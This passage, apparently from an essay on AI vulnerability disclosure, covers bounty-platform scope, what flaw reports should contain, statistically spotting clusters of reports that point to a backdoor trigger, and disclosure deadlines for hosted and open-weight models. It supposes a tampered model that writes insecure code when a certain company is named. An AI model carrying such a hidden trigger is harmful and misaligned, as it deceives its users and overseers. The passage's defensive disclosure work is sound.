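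Bounty platforms are only partly neutral, because the companies that use them set the scope. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added categories for AI flaws to their forms, but Piao and colleagues found 49 companies on such platforms whose policies did not mention AI. Researchers who report an AI flaw to these companies may not know whether it qualifies.

### Better evidence and publication deadlines

A useful report would include the full conversation, the model version, the date, any system prompt the reporter can see, and how many attempts did and did not produce the problem. The FLARE-AI form by Longpre and colleagues standardises part of this. But even good evidence only helps if someone reads it. *Make notifications great again* found no sign that demonstrating a flaw worked better than describing it, partly because few recipients engaged with the demonstration.

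Owners could learn more from weak reports by keeping and comparing them. Suppose a developer has closed 1,000 reports of insecure code, and five of them mention the same small company. If that company's name appears in one ordinary coding request in 10,000, the expected number of mentions is 0.1, and the chance of five or more is less than one in 10 million. Even if the developer checked 10,000 equally rare names, the chance of finding such a cluster by accident would be below one in 1,000. The cluster would give engineers a possible trigger to test, though it wouldn't prove tampering, since the company's own employees might have sent all five reports.

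Publication deadlines more directly address an owner's unwillingness to accept a report. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish a flaw. If the prospect of publication raised the chance of exposure in the invented example from 20% to 60%, ignoring the report would cost $90 million on average, more than accepting it. The period should start when the report arrives, so that the owner can't gain time by delaying its conclusion about the report.

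A threat to publish works only if the reporter is free to do so and has convincing evidence. A single strange output would not worry an owner much. Companies' disclosure terms also differ. Google lets researchers choose when to publish but expects advance notice, and Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing. OpenAI requires people who report a security incident through its encrypted form to share the information "unconditionally", which appears to rule out setting a deadline.

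A ninety-day disclosure deadline may be too long for a model that its owner hosts. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, so an owner with a clean version could stop the harm long before it understood the cause. Open-weight models are harder to fix because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the trigger would help attackers exploit every deployer that had not replaced its copy, but saying nothing would give those deployers no reason to replace it. A reporter could reduce the danger by first publishing the hash of the affected file and the evidence of tampering, then withholding the trigger until deployers had time to switch.
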